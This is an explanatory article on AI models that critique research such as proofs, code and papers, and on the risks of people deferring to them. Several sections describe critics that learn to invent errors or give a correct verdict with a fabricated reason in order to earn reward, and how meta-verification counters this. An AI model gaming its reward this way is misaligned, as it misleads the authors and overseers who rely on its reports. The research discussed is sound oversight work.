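# AI as a critic of researchers' work, and the risk of deferring to it

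## What does an AI critic do, and what is deference to it?

An AI critic looks for faults in a piece of work and explains them, rather than producing the work. Most are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Researchers run them on mathematical proofs, code and drafts of papers, sometimes privately before submission and sometimes as part of peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper for a journal or conference. Deference means acting on the critic's report without checking it, whether or not the report is right. This includes being reassured when the critic finds no faults.

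Suppose Lemma 3.2 of a draft states that n² is greater than 2n for every whole number n from 2 upwards. (A lemma is a smaller result that the main theorem rests on.) A critic reports that the lemma fails for n = 2, because both sides equal 4. A report of one specific alleged error like this is a flag. The author can confirm the arithmetic in seconds, but she still has to decide what to do. She can restrict the lemma to n ≥ 3 or weaken "greater than" to "at least", and either way she has to check whether the main theorem uses the strict inequality at n = 2. If page one of the draft assumes n ≥ 3 throughout, the flag is a false alarm, meaning a flag on something correct. If she just pastes in the critic's rewording without thinking it through, she is deferring to the critic, even if the rewording turns out to be good.

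Flags on published mathematics are less clear-cut. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his research areas. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of certain maps (roughly, which inputs a map sends to the same output), but that the theorem still seemed to hold under the correct description. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. A specialist can check the reported mistake by reading one part of the proof, but confirming that the theorem still holds means redoing the calculation.

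### Why some flags are cheap to check

Castillo-Ramirez values AI checking mainly because confirming a reported error takes much less effort than checking a whole paper. If an AI reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and gives the failing case, he can confirm the problem in minutes, while checking every proof in the paper might take him weeks. This is partly because a single counterexample disproves a statement about every n, but a proof has to cover every n.

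Many flags lack this property. "The control group is inadequate" doesn't identify a single case that would settle the matter, and the author may need new data to answer it. A flag alleging a gap in step 7 of a proof can take as long to judge as step 7 took to write. The effort of checking therefore depends on the form of the flag as well as the difficulty of the underlying work, and a critic that supplies the failing case helps the author much more than one that only expresses doubt.

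### Critiques, scores, verdicts and certificates

All of the flags above are from critiques, in which the critic alleges particular faults and gives reasons. AI systems that assess research also produce other kinds of output, which require different kinds of trust.

*Tech Overview*, by Jiang and Ng, describes a free AI reviewer that normally writes comments but can also score a paper from 1 to 10. It marks the paper on seven dimensions, including originality, soundness of experiments and clarity, and combines the marks using a linear formula fitted to 150 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 147 other submissions, the rank correlation was 0.42 between the AI's score and one human reviewer's, and 0.41 between two human reviewers' scores, where 1 would mean identical orderings. These figures measure agreement with reviewers, who themselves agree only loosely, and are little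 evidence of whether the papers were correct. An author can also do little to check a score, because the number doesn't identify which claim is false.

A verdict goes further and is a judgment to accept or reject. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), announced AI-written reviews for its 2026 conference, it ruled out numerical ratings from the AI and automated decisions. The AI reviews were added to those by human reviewers, in a pilot on which Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) later reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, want a similar separation for reviewers generally. They propose that whoever writes a critique should not be able to turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject alone, and that someone independent should first check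 the evidence behind it. They argue that most of what reviewers judge has no reliable right answer at the time of decision. They class technical correctness as only partly checkable then, and novelty and significance as not checkable at all. A well-made flag can still be useful, because the reader can test it without knowing anything about its source. With a bare verdict, the reader has nothing to test and can rely only on the standing of whoever issued it.

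Formal certificates are at the other extreme. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) define a certificate as a short object that establishes a claim and can be checked efficiently. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs in full formal detail. A small program called the kernel, about 8,000 lines in its reference version, then accepts or rejects the proof. The process that found the proof can be arbitrarily unreliable, because only the kernel needs to be trustworthy.

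The kernel cannot establish that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could override Lean's standard definition of the natural numbers and then "prove" a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. If a theorem's statement is not already in Lean's mathematics library, a Lean expert therefore has to confirm that the formal version matches the claim.

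The counterexample at n = 2 is a certificate of error by Freer and Subramanian's definition, but "no errors found" does not certify anything, because it gives the reader nothing to check.

### How much a flag, or silence, is worth

Precision and recall measure how good a critic is. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors in the work that it flags.

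Suppose a body of work contains 1,000 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and the critic flags 60% of the wrong claims (its recall) and 2% of the correct ones. These figures are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Correct claims | 19 | 951 | 970 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

The critic raises about 37 flags and 18 of them are real, so its precision is 48%. About half of what it reports is wrong, even though it errs on only one correct claim in fifty. The explanation is that correct claims outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one, so a small rate of false alarms still yields a lot of them. In general, if a share b of the claims is wrong, the recall is r and the critic wrongly flags a share f of the correct claims, then

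precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

The same critic would have a precision of 77% on sloppy work in which 10% of the claims were wrong, and 23% on careful work in which 1% were. Precision therefore depends on both the critic and the material it reads, and a figure from error-ridden test papers will overstate the critic's precision on good ones.

Whether 48% is good enough depends on how long each flag takes to check. At five minutes per flag, the author can check all 37 in about three hours, while checking every claim at that pace would take 83 hours. At a day per flag, the 19 false alarms alone would take almost four working weeks.

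The critic did not flag the other 963 claims. Twelve of these are wrong, or 1.25%, down from 3% before the check. The absence of a flag is evidence that a claim is correct, since it cuts the chance of error by more than half, but it is far from proof, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. If errors are independent, a paper with 20 such claims and no flags has a 22% chance of containing at least one wrong claim, down from 46% before the check.

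In Castillo-Ramirez's informal trial, all five of the AI's flags identified real mistakes. That is perfect precision, but the sample is tiny, and a critic with a true precision of 80% would get the same result about one time in three. He could measure precision by checking the flags, but he could not learn anything about recall from them, and he says that he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed. Measuring recall requires someone to know all the errors beforehand, so testers often add deliberate mistakes, called planted errors, to a text.

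### Accepting, rejecting and not looking

A good critic helps only if people respond to it well. For each flag there are four possible outcomes.

| | Author accepts the flag | Author rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is right | The author fixes a real error | Under-reliance: the error stays |
| Flag is wrong | Over-reliance: the author changes a correct claim | The correct claim stands |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the same two terms for AI advice in general. Both are best expressed as rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong flags that the author accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct flags that she rejects. If she accepts 5 of the 19 wrong flags in the example and rejects 3 of the 18 correct ones, her over-reliance rate is 26% and her under-reliance rate is 17%.

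We need both numbers to describe an author who accepts every flag. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that common measures, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer, show how much people rely on the AI but not whether they should. This author's under-reliance rate is zero, yet she can end up with more errors than she started with. Suppose that each of her needless changes turns a correct claim into a wrong one. She fixes 18 errors, leaves the 12 that the critic missed and creates 19 more, so she goes from 30 wrong claims to 31. This is a worst case, since many needless changes would be harmless, but it shows that a piece of work can end up no more correct even when a critic finds most of its errors.

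Experiments often define over-reliance in terms of the person's own first opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. This definition suits researchers whose work is being criticized, because they have already given their first answer by writing a claim down. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right, and that they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. The 1.7% is a share of all the cases in which people started out right, including those in which the AI was right too, so a low figure could mean either that people are hard to mislead or that the AI is seldom wrong.

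Deference and over-reliance overlap, but either can occur without the other. An author who accepts a correct flag without checking it has deferred to the critic without being misled. An author who studies a wrong flag for an hour and is persuaded by it has over-relied on the critic without deferring to it.

The table also omits the 12 errors that the critic didn't flag, since there was nothing to accept or reject. An author who skips her own check of a section because the critic flagged nothing there is deferring to it, as is a referee who reads the section less closely for that reason. Treating the absence of flags as proof of correctness is also over-reliance, and it is harder to observe than accepting a bad flag because it leaves no trace in the text.

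### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists were studying both over-reliance on automation and neglect of it long before language models existed. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called the first "misuse" and the second "disuse". They noted that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real problem is. When the problem is rare, most alarms can be false, and people stop paying attention to them.

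Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence contradicts it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where people follow a wrong prompt, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the aid missed it. In one of her experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, some with a monitoring aid and some without. The aid failed to prompt students about 6 of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, though they knew that the gauges on the same screen were always accurate.

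The students also underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. So people can defer to a tool they underrate, and being able to check a prompt does not guarantee that anyone will. Still, students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for students without it. The students were also doing several tasks at once with seconds to respond, so an author with a week to revise has less reason not to check.

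Algorithm aversion makes people less likely to defer. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people forecast real outcomes, such as how well MBA students had done, and then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. Yet people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

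Users of an AI critic with a precision of 48% could easily react like this, because there is an 89% chance that at least one of its first three flags is wrong. The parallel is loose, though, because the participants had to bet on forecasts they could not check in advance, while an author can test a flag before deciding what to do with it. Distrust of algorithms is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They describe earlier evidence as mixed, since people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, but the pattern did not hold in every domain.

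### Where AI critics came from

Much of the research on AI critics grew out of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), refers to systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Developers commonly train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, so if the raters cannot find the bugs in a long program, training rewards programs that merely look right. One remedy is to have a second model point out possible faults, so that raters have the easier job of judging specific objections. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that such critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and in model-written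 code, though the critics sometimes made up problems.

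## How are AI critics trained and tested?

In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a language model summarise one aspect of a passage, such as where a story is set, and paid people to describe the flaws in the summaries. They then trained an existing model further to imitate these comments, a process called fine-tuning. This training did not reward critiques for being correct. The same model also learned to judge whether a summary contained a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful.

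The OpenAI team then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. People who had the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Because a longer list could simply contain more bad complaints, the team included some summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the complaints valid when readers had the critiques and 73% when they did not, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest. However, the task was easy, taking people around ten minutes at most, and there is no objective standard for a good summary.

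### Noticing a flaw and stating it

A model can rate a text as flawed without being able to point to the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each was flawed or its critiques, after people judged which were valid and how serious they were. Using the yes-or-no judgments led to better summaries, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones.

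So the model seemed to have information about quality that it left out of its critiques. The same gap appeared in a logic puzzle but was reversed for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. Some of the extra information may not concern flaws, since a model could mark a summary down for resembling a careless writer's style. Still, a model can list no faults in its critique of a text even if it would answer "yes" when asked whether the text has any.

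### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each output and shifts towards whatever scores well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and an answer, quotes parts of the code and comments on what is wrong with them. Its training had four steps.

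1. Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The team asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed anything severe, nitpicked or made up a problem, and how good it was overall.
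3. The team trained a reward model, a second network that predicts the overall rating.
4. Reinforcement learning moved the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code had no known bug, and planting bugs helped them agree. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse in automated tests.

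### Finding more errors and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to include the real bug, and the likelier it is to include an invented one. They therefore added a search that runs when the critic is in use. The search forces the critic to quote a piece of the code, which commits it to commenting on something. It samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds, which yields 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

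reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A higher λ selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more invented ones. Developers can trade precision for recall this way without retraining the critic. Anyone who deploys a code reviewer, as OpenAI later did, faces the same choice. The team could not say which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

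Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% on code with planted bugs. The difference is probably due partly to the training data, which consisted mostly of planted bugs, and partly to the planted bugs being harder for people to spot. A contractor had already noticed each of the naturally occurring errors, so the test doesn't measure how CriticGPT performs on bugs that everyone overlooked.

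CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each program, but they made fewer comments than the models and often didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely beat the critic, and present the reviewers only as typical of the contractors OpenAI used.

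The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer using the critique. They said that 24% of these critiques had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating, so about three-quarters found nothing that mattered much. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% had their rating lowered by as much. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and a contractor reading a critique may accept a fault that isn't there.

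In another experiment, contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques by people working alone. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. This filtering removes false alarms but doesn't catch bugs that the critic missed.

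An early critic did not make contractors significantly better at choosing between two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The team had needed many samples from ChatGPT to find solutions to these problems, and the critic could not spot the bugs in them with a single critique. The main tests used short programs in a single file, and it is unclear whether any of these results carry over to scientific papers.

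### Why rewards teach critics to invent errors

Suppose a critic gains one point for each real error it flags and loses one for each invented error the rater catches. If the rater catches a share d of invented errors, a flag with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)d on average, which is positive whenever p is above d/(1 + d). That threshold is 50% with a perfect rater, but 9% with a rater who catches one invented error in ten, so training then favours flags that are up to ten times as likely to be wrong as right. This scoring rule is made up, but in general, training rewards guessing more when flags are harder to check.

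Expert labels do not solve this if they cover only the verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier, at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experts scored model-written proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier had to describe any faults and then give a score of its own. Its first reward was

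R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's, and R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the faults the verifier describes, so a verifier could give a bad proof the right score, make up the reason and still earn full reward.

The remedy is meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported errors are real. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses on whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and multiplied its grade into the reward:

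R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Suppose that a proof deserves a score of 0 because step 4 divides by zero, that the layout is correct, and that the meta-verifier makes no mistake.

| Verifier's output | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 and identifies step 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 and invents an error in step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores it 1 and reports no error | 0 | 0 |

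Under the first reward, a verifier that can detect that a proof is bad but cannot find the fault earns the most by inventing one. Saunders and colleagues had measured this gap between rating a text as flawed and stating the flaw. Under the second reward, inventing a fault earns no more than missing the real one. The score still matters, because a meta-verifier that only checks reported faults would not penalize a verifier that never reported any.

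With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise mainly shows that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. The finished system's proofs are better evidence, because human experts marked the final versions. The system refined each proof until the proof passed 64 verification attempts or no rounds were left. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the experts gave the system 118 points out of 120.

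Meta-verification also let DeepSeek label new training data without people. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and repeated meta-verification determined by vote whether the alleged faults were real. If the vote confirmed none of them, the proof was labelled correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human marking. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but if every analysis misses the same error, the flawed proof enters the training data as a correct one.

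### Meta-verification in 2026

Later projects have adapted the idea. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, uses a meta-verification prompt to create training examples but not when the finished system solves problems. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies a meta-verification reward to a model that judges images, and reports better results when the model marks the faulty region with a box than when it explains the fault in words. A box is also easier to check than a paragraph. *ReCrit* (2026) trains on what happens to an answer after criticism, and counts turning a correct solution into a wrong one as a separate failure.

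In the closest successor, *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians annotate the errors in model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Their meta-verifier compares a critic's analysis with the expert's, which is easier than judging it unaided, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Critics trained with the meta-verifier as a reward rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for a reward based on the verdict alone. This is weak evidence, because the difference is fewer than five proofs on a test set of 94. The meta-verifier also cannot screen a critic's flags on a new paper, because no expert annotation exists for it.

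Their experiments also show that the mix of training examples matters. When the team added more expert-annotated proofs, most of them invalid, the critic rejected more invalid proofs but accepted only 57% of the valid ones, down from 66%. Adding about 1,200 valid proofs, made by repairing flawed ones, raised the share of valid proofs accepted to 81%. The team also ran the critic eight times on each proof and accepted only those that passed every time. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by two points. Repeated runs can therefore catch more invalid proofs with only slightly more false alarms, at least for a critic whose errors vary from run to run.

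### Three ways to test a critic

Testers need to know which errors are real, and they have three main ways of finding out.

| Test | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors in sound work | Recall on the planted errors | Recall on natural errors, or whether the other flags are real |
| Use errors that led to corrections or retractions | Recall on errors that someone caught | Recall on errors nobody noticed, or whether the other flags are real |
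| Ask experts to judge each flag | Precision | What the critic missed |

Planting errors in papers takes little effort and lets testers know exactly what a critic should find. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models rewrite passages in papers accepted at a machine-learning conference so that a central claim no longer held, which produced 713 test cases. GPT 5, the best of the five critics they tried, included the planted error among its top ten candidates in 39.1% of cases. A critic can lose marks for reporting a genuine flaw that was already in the original paper. The team used accepted papers partly to reduce that risk, though peer review does not eliminate it.

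The greater worry is that planted errors differ from real ones. The bugs planted to train CriticGPT were more severe than those contractors had found in ordinary answers, and the critic learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

Withdrawn papers contain real errors, but the withdrawal comments often don't specify them. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 withdrawn papers categorized as having critical errors. Only 2,190 of the withdrawal comments clearly specified the error, and further filtering left 1,225 usable cases. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. OpenAI's o3 did best on this set, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

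That recall figure is out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 equation and proof errors from the same collection. Some of the improvement comes from testing only these types of error, since o3 had already found 63% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts. Newer models may also have seen the retraction notices in training.

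The 6.1% precision figure has a different problem, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that did not match an acknowledged error as false. Based on case studies with experts, they thought such flags were highly unlikely to be genuine. *To Err Is Human* (2025) suggests otherwise. Its researchers checked all 316 flags that an AI checker had raised on 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2% and more than four genuine mistakes per paper. Most of these mistakes were minor, and the checker and papers were not the ones Son and colleagues used. But if published papers commonly contain several real mistakes, a test that lists only one or two per paper will count correct flags as false, and 6.1% is better read as a lower bound.

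The same study also measured recall by planting 90 errors, and the checker found 60% of them. Together, the two methods measure both precision and recall, though on different kinds of error. Experts also have to agree on what counts as a substantive mistake. The checker classed 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive and the human reviewers classed 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

A critic tested only on flawed papers can score well by calling every paper flawed. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors". One model, Gemma 3 27B, answered yes for almost every article, so on a test made up entirely of retracted papers it would have appeared to detect them almost perfectly.

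### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of both correct and flawed solutions, so that testers can count a critic's false alarms. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, Python programs, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts explained what was wrong with most of the flawed solutions. Some of the flaws are natural, such as GPT-4's mistakes on medical exam questions, and others are planted. For a set of hard science questions, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, revised many of the drafts to make the errors subtler.

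The datasets can be used to test both whether a critic correctly judges a solution as correct or flawed and whether it names the error that the experts named. On the science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as the best models of early 2025 on the first test and clearly worse on the second. Kong and colleagues found the same gap in newer models. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs in their collection but gave an explanation that matched the expert's for only 55%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons, which could lead an author to repair the wrong step. A test that scored only verdicts would have counted all of these rejections as correct.

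In most of these tests, another model decides whether a critic's explanation matches the known error. Recchia and colleagues warn that such a grader may favour certain styles of explanation. The experts' answers can also be disputed. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians consulted chose the official answer, and the team set those questions aside as unreliable. Experts found it even harder to explain what was wrong with faulty arguments that reached the right verdict about code. Two experts' accounts of the fault matched only 26% of the time, so a critic's low score on these arguments may partly reflect disagreement about what the error was.

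## How well does AI find errors in proofs?

One of the best-documented errors found by an AI critic is in *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, a cryptography preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. A SNARG is a short proof that someone did a long computation correctly, and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. Existing SNARGs rely on idealized models, unusual assumptions or extremely complex machinery. Guan and Yogev claimed to need only "learning with errors" (LWE), a standard assumption that cryptographers expect to hold even against quantum computers. Mohnblatt (2026) recalls in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* that the community celebrated the result. An internal Google model then found that the proof did not work, as Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*.

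### A gap between a definition and a construction

Guan and Yogev's construction uses a random number to condense a long proof into a short digest, which they call a shadow. The preprint's definition required any two valid long proofs that agree in the places where a checker looks to produce the same shadow for every random number. In the actual construction, the shadows matched for nearly every random number but could differ for a few.

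An honest user would never notice the difference, because a value picked at random is practically never bad. Suppose the random number has 100 digits and one value in 10³⁰ is bad (these figures are made up). About 10⁷⁰ bad values then exist, and a cheat can search for one instead of picking at random. The security proof assumed that only one shadow was possible once someone had committed to a proof. A bad random number breaks that assumption, so the security proof does not rule out a convincing SNARG for a false statement.

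Woodruff and colleagues say that simply asking a model to check a proof often produces superficial reviews or invented errors. They used a five-step prompt instead.

1. Write a review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticize that review by verifying every derivation and checking that each alleged error is real and substantial.
3. Rewrite the review accordingly.
4. Criticize it again, and make sure it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
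5. Write the final review.

The prompt also required the model to verify every step before calling a proof complete, and to tag any gap. Steps 2 and 4 serve as meta-verification, but the model is checking its own work and may repeat its mistakes. Mohnblatt's firm, ZK Security, uses a similar loop to audit code. In the firm's tests, the second pass seemed to work better when a different agent or model did it, but Mohnblatt says nobody yet knows why, or whether the effect is real.

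The Google team sent the model's critique to two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who independently reviewed it and the preprint. They confirmed that the gap was real and that the main theorem did not hold without the stronger property. Guan and Yogev agreed and added a note in red to the preprint. According to Mohnblatt, Guan announced the bug a few days after announcing the result and said they did not know how to fix it. A later version dropped the claim about SNARGs from LWE and kept other parts of the work.

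Part of this flag was quick to check, because a cryptographer can compare the two passages it pointed to and see that they don't match. Deciding whether the mismatch was fatal took more work, because someone had to trace where the security proof used the stronger property. Many definitions in mathematics require slightly more than the later arguments use, and in those cases the same kind of flag would lead to a small edit.

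Jain and Jin also noted that the model had flagged other, less relevant issues. Mohnblatt points out that the write-up doesn't make clear whether any of these were false alarms, and that neither the model nor the full prompt is public. He asks whether the technique would work reliably on a large sample of papers. One success shows that a critic can find a subtle flaw in a research paper, but not how often it does.

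### From one prompt to Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google used the same approach to give authors feedback before they submitted papers to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) describe this first trial in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. The tool, known as PAT, later became a more complex system, which *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* describes in detail.

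Its designers wanted to avoid two problems. First, checking difficult mathematics takes a lot of written reasoning, and a model reading a whole paper in one go can run out of room for it. Second, running the model many times and pooling the results produces a long list of issues to check and can still miss the critical error. In the designers' example, each run lists ten possible issues and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. Ten runs give someone about 100 issues to check, and the critical error appears among them once on average. If the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten miss it.

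PAT first divides the paper into segments, such as theory or experiments, and assigns more computing to the harder ones. Review agents (models that each work on part of the task) check the segments in depth, with the full paper available for context. Another agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented papers and theorems. PAT doesn't score or rank papers.

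To measure recall, the team used Son and colleagues' collection of acknowledged errors, but kept only mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs. This left 29 errors in 26 papers.

| Method | Errors found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single prompt | 16 of 29 | 55.2% |
| PAT, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 29 | 89.7% |

A model judged whether each report contained the known error, and one of the researchers checked every judgment. In one functional analysis paper, the model given a single prompt accepted a false claim that certain maps never increase a particular measure of size. PAT constructed a counterexample that undermined the paper's main theorem.

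The gap between the two methods is more informative than either score alone. Both used the same model, so if Gemini had seen some of the retraction notices in training, both scores would probably have been higher. With only 29 errors in the sample, a result of 89.7% is compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 74% and 96%. The sample also includes only acknowledged errors, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed.

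The team goes too far in concluding that nearly all of these authors would have caught their errors if they had used PAT. An author would also have to pick the right flag out of the report and accept it, and the team gives no figure for precision, so we don't know how many wrong flags the report would have contained.

### When PAT challenges correct proofs

Some evidence suggests that PAT's false alarms are common. The team lists wrongly calling a proof or argument incorrect among the three problems that pilot users reported most often. It says it has addressed the other two but is still working on this one, which it expects in any system based on language models. It doesn't describe individual cases. In the surveys of authors, only 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML, a machine-learning conference, considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

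Cohen-Addad and Woodruff add that the first version sometimes had trouble with complex notation and figures. They say that the papers' authors, as experts, could easily tell useful comments from invented ones. But an author who wrongly accepted a false alarm would not have known to report it. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues explain that only a paper's authors could see its feedback. This keeps wrong flags from being held against authors in peer review, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the false alarms.

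The pilots also used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one tested on 29 errors. The 89.7% result therefore doesn't apply to the reviews that authors received in the pilots, and their complaints may not apply to the newer system.

On October 14, 2026, Google released Deep Review, a public successor to PAT. *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the release followed pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts. Deep Review keeps PAT's basic design, lets users choose how much effort the model spends, and attaches each comment to the relevant passage. A review takes 10 to 20 minutes, and *No. 030* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, says that users get two free reviews a week. *A review of Google's AI paper checker* (Byrnes, 2026), an independent review written five days after the launch, called Deep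 Review "impressive, flawed, and historic".

### Searching for counterexamples

An AI critic's claims of error are easier to check if it reports only counterexamples. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a search for them in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

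| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the statement fails as written, but its intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the earlier period, nearly two-thirds of papers had a main theorem that was false as written. Most of these failures mattered little. Of the 422 earlier papers with a counterexample, 39 had a major error, or about one in eleven. A theorem that fails only at n = 2 is an edge case if the author assumed n ≥ 3 throughout but forgot to state it. An author who receives a valid counterexample must therefore still determine whether it undermines the result or only shows that a condition is missing.

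The 1.5% in the last row is only two of 137 papers, so the exact rate is very uncertain. Still, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate of major errors had stayed at 6%, there would be about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer. The share of papers without any counterexample also rose from 36% to 61%, which is far too large a change to be due to sampling.

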